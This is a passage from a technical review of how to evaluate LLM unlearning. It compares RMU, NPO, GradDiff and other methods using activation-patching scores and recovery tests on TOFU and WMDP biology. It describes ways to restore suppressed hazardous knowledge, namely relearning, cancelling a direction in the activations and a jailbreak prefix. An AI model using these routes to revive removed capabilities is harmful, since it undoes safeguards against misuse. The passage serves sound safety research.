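| Not catastrophic | Forget-set performance falls, then returns | Forget-set performance falls and stays low, while other abilities survive |
| Catastrophic | Performance collapses everywhere, then returns | Performance collapses everywhere and stays low |

A successful removal should look like the top right cell. Irreversibility alone is not a sign of success, because the broad damage in the bottom right cell is also lasting.

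Single unlearning requests produced reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. With gradient ascent at 5 × 10⁻⁶, Yi-6B's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 60.3% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 50.9% on the retain set. Relearning brought the scores back to 76.9% and 65.5%. CKA and PCA similarity stayed near 1 in almost every layer. The paper sets no exact boundary between its categories of forgetting, and many applications would treat a loss of almost 15 points on the retain set as serious damage.

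### Two collapsed models with different prospects

After 100 requests, gradient ascent caused a collapse at all three learning rates. The table gives the results for Yi-6B, with accuracy in per cent. The distances are averages over four runs.

| Learning rate and stage | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | PCA distance, forget set | PCA distance, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 | 0 |
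| 3 × 10⁻⁶, unlearned | 16.8 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶, relearned | 80.8 | 65.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶, unlearned | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶, relearned | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, unlearned | 0.05 | 0.0 | 133.2 | 121.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, relearned | 2.1 | 1.8 | 104.6 | 95.3 |

The models unlearned at the two higher rates both look broken, with forget-set accuracy of about 9% and 0%. The model with a distance of 11.5 recovered completely, while the one with a distance of 133.2 stayed broken. The distances varied considerably between runs, but their 95% confidence intervals (1.7 to 21.4 and 60 to 206) do not overlap.

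In another run, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, forget-set accuracy was also 0%, with a PCA distance of 31.7. Relearning on the whole forget set raised accuracy to 79.2%. Two models can therefore both score zero after unlearning but differ greatly in how much they recover. In these runs, the PCA distance measured before relearning indicated which model would recover more.

The other measures showed the same pattern. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, CKA dropped close to zero in most layers and did not recover. The Fisher values in the middle and deep layers fell by several orders of magnitude and stayed low after relearning. At the lower rates, these changes were smaller and largely reversed.

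The model unlearned at 6 × 10⁻⁶ also shows how hard it can be to reach knowledge that is still in the weights. Paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prefix, five examples from the forget set, and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to raise accuracy above 0.03%. Fine-tuning on an amount of text equal to the size of the forget set raised it to 75.9% with retain-set text and 65.7% with unrelated text.

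A model can predict much of an abstract or a piece of code from general knowledge of English and programming, without having trained on that text, so part of the rise to 65.7% must be recovered language ability. The accuracy of a model retrained without the forget set would show how much of the recovery was specific to that set, but the paper does not report this.

The effect of a learning rate also depends on the task. On the mathematics problems, six unlearning requests at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 80.1% to 0%. Relearning restored it to 77.8%. After 100 requests at the same rate, the score stayed at 0% even after relearning, whereas Yi-6B had recovered from 100 requests at that rate on the simpler texts.

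### Measuring outside the forget set

The researchers took the same measurements on forget-set, retain-set and unrelated texts. When a model is broadly damaged, its activations move on all three. The Yi-6B model that stayed broken had a retain-set distance of 121.5, or 91% of its forget-set distance. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the retain-set distance was 76% of the forget-set distance, and accuracy had collapsed on both sets there too. If the researchers had measured only the forget set, they could have mistaken this general movement for a targeted change.

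Activation measurements on the retain set are also useful because some accuracy tests don't detect the damage. After 100 unlearning requests at 3 × 10⁻⁶, Yi-6B's retain-set accuracy had fallen to 14.4%, but it still scored 69.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, compared with 73.1% before.

RMU was more selective at 3 × 10⁻⁶, with distances of 1.58 on the forget set and 0.62 on the retain set, and accuracies of 48.9% and 58.6%. Relearning restored forget-set accuracy to 79.8%, so the change was targeted but reversible. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, RMU's accuracy also collapsed on both sets, to 2.3% and 5.1%, and the retain-set distance rose to 61% of the forget-set distance. Relearning then raised forget-set accuracy to only 45.5%.

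### No common threshold

No single PCA distance separates reversible from irreversible forgetting. With gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B reached a distance of 40.4 and recovered to 77.0%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 33.9 and stayed at 0.2%. Such differences are to be expected because the distance depends on the size of a model's activations.

A shorter distance did not always mean a better recovery, even within one model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct treated with gradient ascent had a distance of 2.6 and recovered from 0% to 77.2%. An NPO version had a distance of 1.3 but reached only 43.6% after relearning. NPO may have changed the model in ways that the first two components do not capture.

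How much relearning reduces the distance also depends on the texts. In Yi-6B, gradient ascent at 3 × 10⁻⁵ with TOFU's invented biographies gave a distance of only 12.0, but relearning brought it no lower than 11.0. On the abstracts and code, relearning had almost fully reversed a distance of 11.5.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* claims that the measures predict recovery only under a fixed protocol, with the same limited set of relearning data. Developers could calibrate the distance by unlearning one model at several learning rates and relearning each version. They could then use it to choose a setting for that model and method, but a distance reported in another paper would not be a reliable guide.

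### The nearest case to targeted, lasting forgetting

The main experiments produced no case of forgetting that was both lasting and limited to the forget set. GradDiff shows how narrow the range of useful learning rates can be. After 100 unlearning requests at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy was almost unchanged at 78.8%. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, it fell to 3.6%, and retain-set accuracy fell to 3.1%.

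The researchers came closest when they combined GradDiff with WAGLE, which updates only the weights that matter most for unlearning. They applied 50 unlearning requests to Yi-6B, then ran relearning on text from outside the forget set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Learning rate and stage | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | PCA distance, forget set | PCA distance, retain set |
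|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵, unlearned | 37.8 | 55.9 | 11.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵, relearned on retain-set text | 46.9 | 58.3 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵, unlearned | 27.8 | 51.4 | 26.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁵, relearned on unrelated text | 31.5 | 53.5 | 24.6 | 8.1 |

At 4 × 10⁻⁵, the forget-set distance was about three times the retain-set distance, so the change was much more selective than with plain gradient ascent. Relearning recovered only 3.7 of the 51.1 points lost on the forget set. But the model also lost 14.1 points on the retain set, where it remained 12.0 points below the original after relearning. Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, with smaller losses on both sets.

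The paper calls this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", because the relearning test was weak. It used no forget-set text, and in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. In the gradient-ascent run at 6 × 10⁻⁶, unrelated text equal to 30% of the forget set raised accuracy only to 6.5%, while an amount equal to the whole set raised it to 65.7%, so a longer test might also have restored more of the WAGLE model's accuracy.

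The forget-set accuracy of 27.8% is low enough to suggest that unlearning disrupted the model's general ability to process text of this kind, in addition to any removal of what it had learned from the forget set. A model that had never trained on these abstracts and code files should still predict many of their tokens, just as the original model predicts 65.5% of tokens on the retain set.

### How the Unlearning Depth Score works

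All the measures so far compare activations without testing whether the model can still use the information in them. A more direct test is to intervene in the model and see how its answers change. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) did this with image classifiers and 12 unlearning methods. The study identified internal features specific to the forgotten class and strengthened them while the model ran. With most of the methods, the model recognised much of the forgotten class again, which suggests that these methods had suppressed the capability rather than removed it.

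The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) applies a similar idea to language models. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* computes it from three models: the original, the unlearned model, and a retrained model that never had the forget data. The calculation has six steps:

1. Take a forget-set question and its correct answer, and mark the part of the answer that contains the fact. Run the text through the original model and record the log probability of each token in that part.
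2. Run the same text through the retrained model. Copy its residual-stream vectors at one layer into the original model, at the positions where the model predicts the fact, and let the original model's remaining layers finish the computation. Record how far the average log probability of the fact drops. Call this drop Δ₁, and repeat the step for every layer.
3. Keep only the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05. At these layers, the original model has knowledge that the retrained model lacks.
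4. Repeat the copying with the unlearned model's vectors, and call the drop Δ₂.
5. At each layer, divide Δ₂ by Δ₁. Set negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1.
6. Average the ratios, giving each layer a weight equal to its Δ₁. Then average over all the questions.

If the unlearned model still has the fact, its vectors let the original model answer correctly, so Δ₂ is near 0 and the score is low. If the fact is gone, the unlearned model's vectors should cause as large a drop as the retrained model's, and the score is near 1.

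The paper gives an example from TOFU in which the correct answer is "historical fiction". The unlearned model had been trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. The table shows some of the layers.

| Layer | Drop with retrained model's vectors (Δ₁) | Drop with unlearned model's vectors (Δ₂) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
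| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

At layer 15, the retrained model's vectors multiply the average token probability by e^−1.713, or about 0.18, while the unlearned model's vectors multiply it by about 0.65. The weighted average of these five ratios is 0.20, and the score over all the qualifying layers is 0.209. Most of the knowledge is still usable, so the model's refusal is suppression.

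A simpler tool, the logit lens, gave the opposite result. It converts a middle layer's vector into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. By this measure, erasure scored 0.801 and appeared complete at layers 7 to 13. The unlearned model's vectors had apparently moved to directions that the logit lens could not decode but the remaining layers could still process.

UDS can also show that a method affects some facts more than others. One model trained only to answer "I don't know" scored 0.076 overall, but 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other kind, including names and book titles.

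### How well the score separates known cases

The researchers first checked UDS on models trained on different shares of the forget set. Among Llama models with one billion parameters, the original scored 0.002, a model trained without 10% of the forget set scored 0.153, and one trained without half of it scored 0.496. The model trained without any of the forget set scored 1, but it was also the reference, so its score follows from the formula.

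The researchers then compared UDS with 19 other measures on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. Each measure's score is the probability that it ranks a random pair of models, one from each group, in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. In a second test, they used 150 models unlearned with eight methods and checked how stable each measure was when they stored the weights at lower precision or fine-tuned the model for one pass through the forget set. The best possible score in this test is 1.

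| Measure | Separates the two groups | Stable at lower precision | Stable under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

CKA and Fisher information were poor at identifying which models had trained on the forget set. According to the paper, unlearning can change the arrangement of activations without removing knowledge, and Fisher information reflects the course of training more than what a model knows. On Yi-6B, the same measures distinguished recoverable models from permanently broken ones. The two results are consistent because recognising severe damage is easier than detecting whether a healthy model has learned a few invented biographies.

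All these tests used TOFU, and the comparison of measures used only a one-billion-parameter model. It is unclear how well UDS would work for broader capabilities such as those in WMDP, where an answer may depend on several facts and steps of reasoning.

### The need for a retrained model

Calculating Δ₁ for UDS requires a retrained model, which rarely exists for large models. Without one, researchers can average Δ₂ alone over all layers and questions. This average ranked the 150 unlearned models almost the same way as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. However, the average doesn't show how close a model is to complete removal, because it has no reference value for a complete loss of the knowledge.

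A model trained from scratch on filtered data, such as one from O'Brien and colleagues, may not be a suitable substitute. Unlike in TOFU, the two models may not start from the same weights, so their layers may represent information differently. Copying vectors between them could then ruin the answer even if both had stored the fact, which would make Δ₁ too large and the score too low.

### When disrupted activations count as erased

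As mentioned for RMU, UDS can count disruption as removal. Suppose the retrained model's vectors cause a drop of 2 at some layer. An unlearned model that lacks the fact would also cause a drop of about 2, giving a ratio of about 1. An RMU model that still has the fact might cause a drop of 8 because of its added vector. The ratio would be 4, but the formula reduces it to 1, so both models get the same score.

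The validation on 60 models can't rule out the problem, because it compared models trained with and without the forget data and included none that unlearning had disrupted. The paper recommends also checking the model's general abilities.

The UNDIAL results show why that check is needed. The UNDIAL model selected for the paper's ranking of methods had a UDS of 0.871, the highest of the eight and well above the 0.77 threshold for erased knowledge. Its combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness was only 0.088 before the researchers added UDS to the formula. The combined score is a harmonic mean, and the privacy part was 0.091, so the forgetting or usefulness part must have been below 0.09. The model therefore either still showed signs of retaining the answers or had lost most of its usefulness, despite its high UDS.

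Reporting the ratios before they are cut off at 1 would reveal some of these cases, since values far above 1 suggest disruption. Researchers could also copy the unlearned model's vectors on retain-set questions, where a large drop would indicate broad damage. This check would not detect disruption that occurs only on the targeted topic. For a model like RMU's, researchers could first cancel the added direction, as in the experiment on Zephyr-7B, and then compute UDS again. If the score fell sharply, much of the apparent erasure would have come from the added direction.

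## Checking a diagnosis with recovery tests

Suppression and removal can look the same on every signal covered so far, so telling them apart requires a recovery test. If a small intervention restores the lost performance and could not have taught the model the material, the knowledge was still in the weights.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers took a model with a certain capability and trained it to behave like one that had never been exposed to it. The model still regained the capability faster than would be expected if it had lost it. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to show that a capability has been removed.

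Internal signals can mislead in the same way once models are trained to improve them. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted activations from the middle and later layers into tokens and checked whether the top ten included the name of a TOFU author the model was meant to forget. They scaled the score so that 0 matches the retrained model and 1 matches the original. When they trained models to lower this score, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten facts that returned in a recovery test rose from 28% to 39%.

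### Why unrelated training can restore knowledge

Some recovery tests cancel a direction in the activations, as in the experiment on RMU described earlier. Others train the model briefly on new text. If that text covers the unlearned material, the model may learn it again, so a higher score does not show that the knowledge had survived.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, demonstrated this in networks small enough for researchers to read the knowledge directly from the weights. They trained two-layer networks to recognise logical formulas such as "A, B, C and D are all true, or E, F, G and H are all true", and treated each clause as one piece of knowledge. They then erased a clause in one of three ways:

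- Gradient ascent raised the loss on the clause.
- The task vector method computed how further training on the clause would change the weights, then applied the opposite change.
- Distillation trained a second network to imitate the first, using only data without the clause.

A network counted as recovered if, after more training, it recognised the clause in at least 80% of the cases where the clause was true. The table gives the share of networks that recovered, with the median number of passes through the data in brackets.

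| Erasure method | Trained on the erased clause | Trained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% (7) | 46% (37) |
| Task vector | 100% (10) | 83% (14) |
| Distillation | 100% (17) | 0% |

The distilled networks had never been trained on the clause. All of them learned it from data about that clause alone, but none learned it from data covering all the clauses. Training only on the other clauses is a cleaner test because a network can't learn the missing clause from it. In that test, many networks treated with the first two methods recovered the clause, but none of the distilled networks did.

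The weights help explain the difference. Gradient ascent and the task vector method had barely changed the direction of the weights that encoded the clause. On average, more than 90% of the later movement in the task vector networks was along the same line as the original edit, compared with about 42% for random movement of four weights. Kodama and colleagues conclude that training on other clauses tends to restore the network's original encoding, but they have not yet tested this explanation on large language models.

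### Six unlearned versions of one model

A 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong applied recovery tests to six released models. All six started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions, and each had undergone unlearning on that topic with a different method. The methods were RMU, NPO, GradDiff, IDK-AP, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU. IDK-AP trains a model to say "I don't know", and the two ILU methods add a technique meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

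The study briefly trained each model on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then repeated the WMDP and MMLU tests. As a control, the original model received the same training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the share of the lost biology score that came back, which for RMU is (69.5 − 28.1) / (73.2 − 28.1), or 92%.

| Method | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Biology loss recovered |
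|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 92% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 | 61% |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 48% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 37% |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 | 59% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 14% |

Researchers need to interpret a recovery on the target topic alongside the change in general ability. If unlearning suppressed only the target topic, training that restores it should raise the biology score and leave MMLU about the same. RMU fits this pattern, gaining 41.4 points on biology and losing 3.3 on MMLU. If unlearning damaged the whole model, training that repairs it should raise both scores, which fits GradDiff's gains of 27.7 points on biology and 29.8 on MMLU.

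This comparison helps explain why the biology score was low, but a general repair doesn't mean that the biology knowledge had been removed. Training on school mathematics can't have taught the GradDiff model enough virology to score 54.1%, so much of that knowledge must have survived the damage too.

### The same comparison in a second study

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, provide independent support. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, then trained each unlearned model briefly on a small part of the forget set. They measured general ability on MMLU, leaving out the subjects closest to the target. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after this training.

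| Model | WMDP biology | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| NPO | 52.9 → 69.4 | 62.9 → 64.7 |
| DPO | 64.1 → 69.8 | 64.1 → 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.8 → 28.7 |
| GradDiff | 24.7 → 27.2 | 24.0 → 25.7 |

The RMU model regained almost all of its biology score with no change in general ability, as in the six-model study. Its score on near-topic biology questions also rose from 60.0% to 77.5%, its original level, although that set was small. So the near-topic loss was probably suppression as well.

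The training text came from the forget set, so new learning could explain some of the gain. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues withstood far longer training on related text.

The share of its loss that a model recovers is more informative than the number of points it regains. The DPO model, for example, regained only 5.7 points on biology, but that was everything it had lost. Ataee and Triantafillou report that models with larger internal changes on the forget set tended to regain more points. But all five models that had changed without collapsing regained at least 97% of their loss on biology, so this correlation may mainly reflect how much each model had lost.

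### Cancelling a direction in the six models

The LessWrong study also repeated the cancellation experiment from Arditi and Chughtai's *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which had used Zephyr-7B. On Llama-3, cancelling the direction recovered 57% of the lost biology score for RMU, 61% for ILU-RMU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP. MMLU stayed about the same. There was no confirmed recovery for GradDiff or NPO-ILU.

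The controls make these results more convincing. Cancelling any direction in a model's activations could change its answers, so the controls were random directions and a matched direction constructed in the same way as the real one. None produced a significant recovery when cancelled.

Each recovery figure is the best result from several versions of the procedure, 16 for every method except RMU and ILU-RMU. Choosing the best of 16 results can raise a score by luck alone, probably by about two points with 1,273 questions. That matters little for NPO's gain of 29.8 points but more for IDK-AP's 7.2.

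### Diagnosing each model

We can now apply the signals to the six models, starting with unrelated questions and ending with recovery. The baseline is the 63.7% that Gandikota and colleagues measured on MMLU for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The LessWrong study did not measure activation norms, fluency scores or performance on near-topic questions for any of the models, so the verdicts do not use them.

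| Model | Unrelated questions | Written answers | Recovery after mathematics training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Near the original | Coherence not scored | Large, target only | Suppression |
| ILU-RMU | Near the original | Coherence not scored | Moderate, target only | Mostly suppression |
| NPO | About 9 points lower | Incoherent on any prompt | Moderate, target only | Broad damage, probably with suppression |
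| NPO-ILU | About 9 points lower | Incoherent | Moderate, mostly target | Broad damage, possibly with suppression |
| GradDiff | At chance | Incoherent | Large, target and general | Broad damage, partly repaired |
| IDK-AP | About 16 points lower | Coherence not scored | Small, target only | Some broad damage, otherwise unresolved |

RMU is the clearest case, because two different interventions each restored more than half of the lost score. The main uncertainty is how the Llama-3 model kept the knowledge out of its answers. Results from other RMU models suggest that the forgotten topics trigger disrupted output. When Ling and colleagues asked one such model which blood cells carry oxygen, it wrote about a group of people involved in accidents in 2019. If the Llama-3 model does the same, its activation norms should differ clearly from the original model's on forget-set text but stay close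 to them on unrelated text.

For ILU-RMU, both interventions recovered 61% of the lost score, so most of the loss was suppression. Refusal is unlikely to be the main cause of the low score. Cancelling a direction linked to refusal cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the biology score did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. The remaining 39% of the loss could be removed knowledge or knowledge that neither intervention could reach.

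**NPO and NPO-ILU.** The NPO model's MMLU score of 54.6% suggests moderate damage, but the model writes incoherent text whatever the prompt. The increase in its biology score is hard to interpret because a model can choose the right letter without being able to explain the answer. The author describes NPO-ILU's smaller gain as a shift in which letter is most probable rather than a recovery.

Changing answer letters at random would leave accuracy near 25%, but NPO reached 49.3% after training and 56.4% after cancellation, so some information about the right answers was probably still in the weights. A test that required written answers could show whether the model can use that information for more than choosing letters.

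Broad damage is enough to explain the GradDiff model's low biology score, because its MMLU score was also at chance. It is unclear whether unlearning also affected biology separately. After training, the model had recovered about 77% of its lost MMLU score but only 59% of its lost biology score. The difference could come from extra suppression or removal of biology knowledge, or from specialist knowledge being harder to restore than general knowledge.

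Neither intervention restored much of the IDK-AP model's biology score. The mathematics training lowered its MMLU score by 6.2 points, which may have masked some of the recovery. The model also complied with most harmful requests, whereas the original refused 98% of them. A low WMDP score would not reveal this loss of a safety behaviour.

All six diagnoses depend on one author's work with one original model and one unrelated training set. Ataee and Triantafillou's results support the verdict on RMU but differ on NPO. Their NPO model regained nearly all of its biology score and kept most of its general ability. A diagnosis therefore applies to a particular trained model, not to every model treated with the same method.

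### Reading the recovered answers

To check whether the recovered answers reflected real knowledge, the author had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write out their reasoning after the cancellation test. The table shows the percentage of these texts in each of three groups. "Recovered" answers became correct after the intervention, and "stable" ones were correct both before and after.

| Answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Right letter without support | Contradictory or incoherent |
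|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, recovered | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, stable | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| ILU-RMU, recovered | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| ILU-RMU, stable | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Only 40 to 47% of the recovered answers had reasoning that supported them, but much of the contradiction was already present in the unlearned models. For RMU, 37% of the texts were contradictory for both recovered and stable answers, compared with about 7% for the original model. The intervention made more of the model's knowledge available but did not repair its ability to reason in writing about that knowledge.

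Lucky guesses also explain some of the unsupported answers. The RMU model scored 53.9% after cancellation. If it could answer 38.5% of the questions from knowledge and guessed on the rest, it would get another 15.4% of the questions right by chance. About 29% of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses.

The samples were small. The percentages all fit groups of 30 texts, and at that size the 40% figure would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The difference between 40% for recovered answers and 63% for stable ones could therefore be chance. A smaller check after the mathematics training gave a similar pattern, but it was not blinded, so the author's expectations could have affected the labels.

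These results suggest that the 92% recovery in RMU's benchmark score overstates how much usable knowledge returned. There is still evidence that knowledge survived, because a substantial share of the recovered answers included supporting reasoning.

### When nothing comes back

A failed recovery test does not prove that unlearning removed the capability, because a badly damaged model also fails to recover. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, the most heavily damaged models stayed near zero on both the forget set and the retain set after relearning. In Ataee and Triantafillou's study, the gradient ascent model stayed near chance on both biology and general questions. A reader who saw only the biology score could mistake this collapse for strong resistance to recovery.

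Broad damage does not always prevent recovery, however. On Zephyr-7B, the gradient ascent model started near chance on general questions too, but regained an average of 16.5 points on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions.

Recovery can also be close to zero because the unlearning did nothing. Ataee and Triantafillou's RMU settings left Qwen3-32B at 83.0% on WMDP biology, slightly above the original model's 81.5%. The recovery test then raised its average WMDP score by only 0.1 points, because the model had no loss to reverse. Interpreting a recovery figure therefore requires the scores before unlearning and before the recovery test.

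In other cases, the intervention may be wrong for the model. Cancelling a direction produced no confirmed recovery in the GradDiff model from the LessWrong study, but mathematics training raised its biology score by 27.7 points. With only the cancellation test, the author would have missed the surviving knowledge.

A weak intervention can fail to restore performance even when a stronger one succeeds. Ling and colleagues placed an unrelated MMLU question before each WMDP biology question to test whether a harmless context would restore an RMU model's answers. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 27.7% with the extra question and 27.3% without it. Arditi and Chughtai's cancellation experiment recovered about 71% of the biology score that an RMU version of the same model had lost.

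The choice of training text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) used gradient ascent to unlearn part of TOFU, then trained the model on different harmless texts. Texts on a related topic brought back none of the forgotten keywords, while texts with a similar sentence structure restored them quickly. A failure to recover therefore applies only to the training that was tried, and several different tests give stronger evidence than one.

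The best evidence for removal is that a model keeps its general abilities and recovers no more than a retrained model does. Song and colleagues made this comparison in their main experiment on TOFU. They trained unlearned models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They gave the retrained model the same training and subtracted its gains from those of each unlearned model to estimate how much of the improvement was recovery rather than new learning.

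Models treated with the same method differed widely. For each of two methods, the table compares two groups of models that Song and colleagues separated by their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). "Facts revived" is the share of forgotten facts that returned after training, and model utility measures performance on other questions.

| Models | UDS | Facts revived | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, low UDS | 0.34 | 80.0% | 0.44 |
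| GradDiff, high UDS | 0.97 | 2.5% | 0.56 |
| RMU, low UDS | 0.17 | 69.5% | not given |
| RMU, high UDS | 0.99 | 0% | not given |

The evidence for removal is stronger for the GradDiff models with a high UDS than for the RMU models with a high UDS. Few of the GradDiff models' forgotten facts returned, and their utility was higher than that of the models that recovered. The RMU models recovered nothing, but they have no utility score, so broad damage could explain this. Their UDS of 0.99 does not rule out damage, because disrupted activations can also produce a high score.

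Even a convincing result for a whole model is little help in judging any single fact. Song and colleagues' internal score predicted how quickly models would recover; its rank correlation with the number of training steps needed was −0.70. But when they used it to predict which facts would return, it ranked a returning fact above a non-returning one only 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing.
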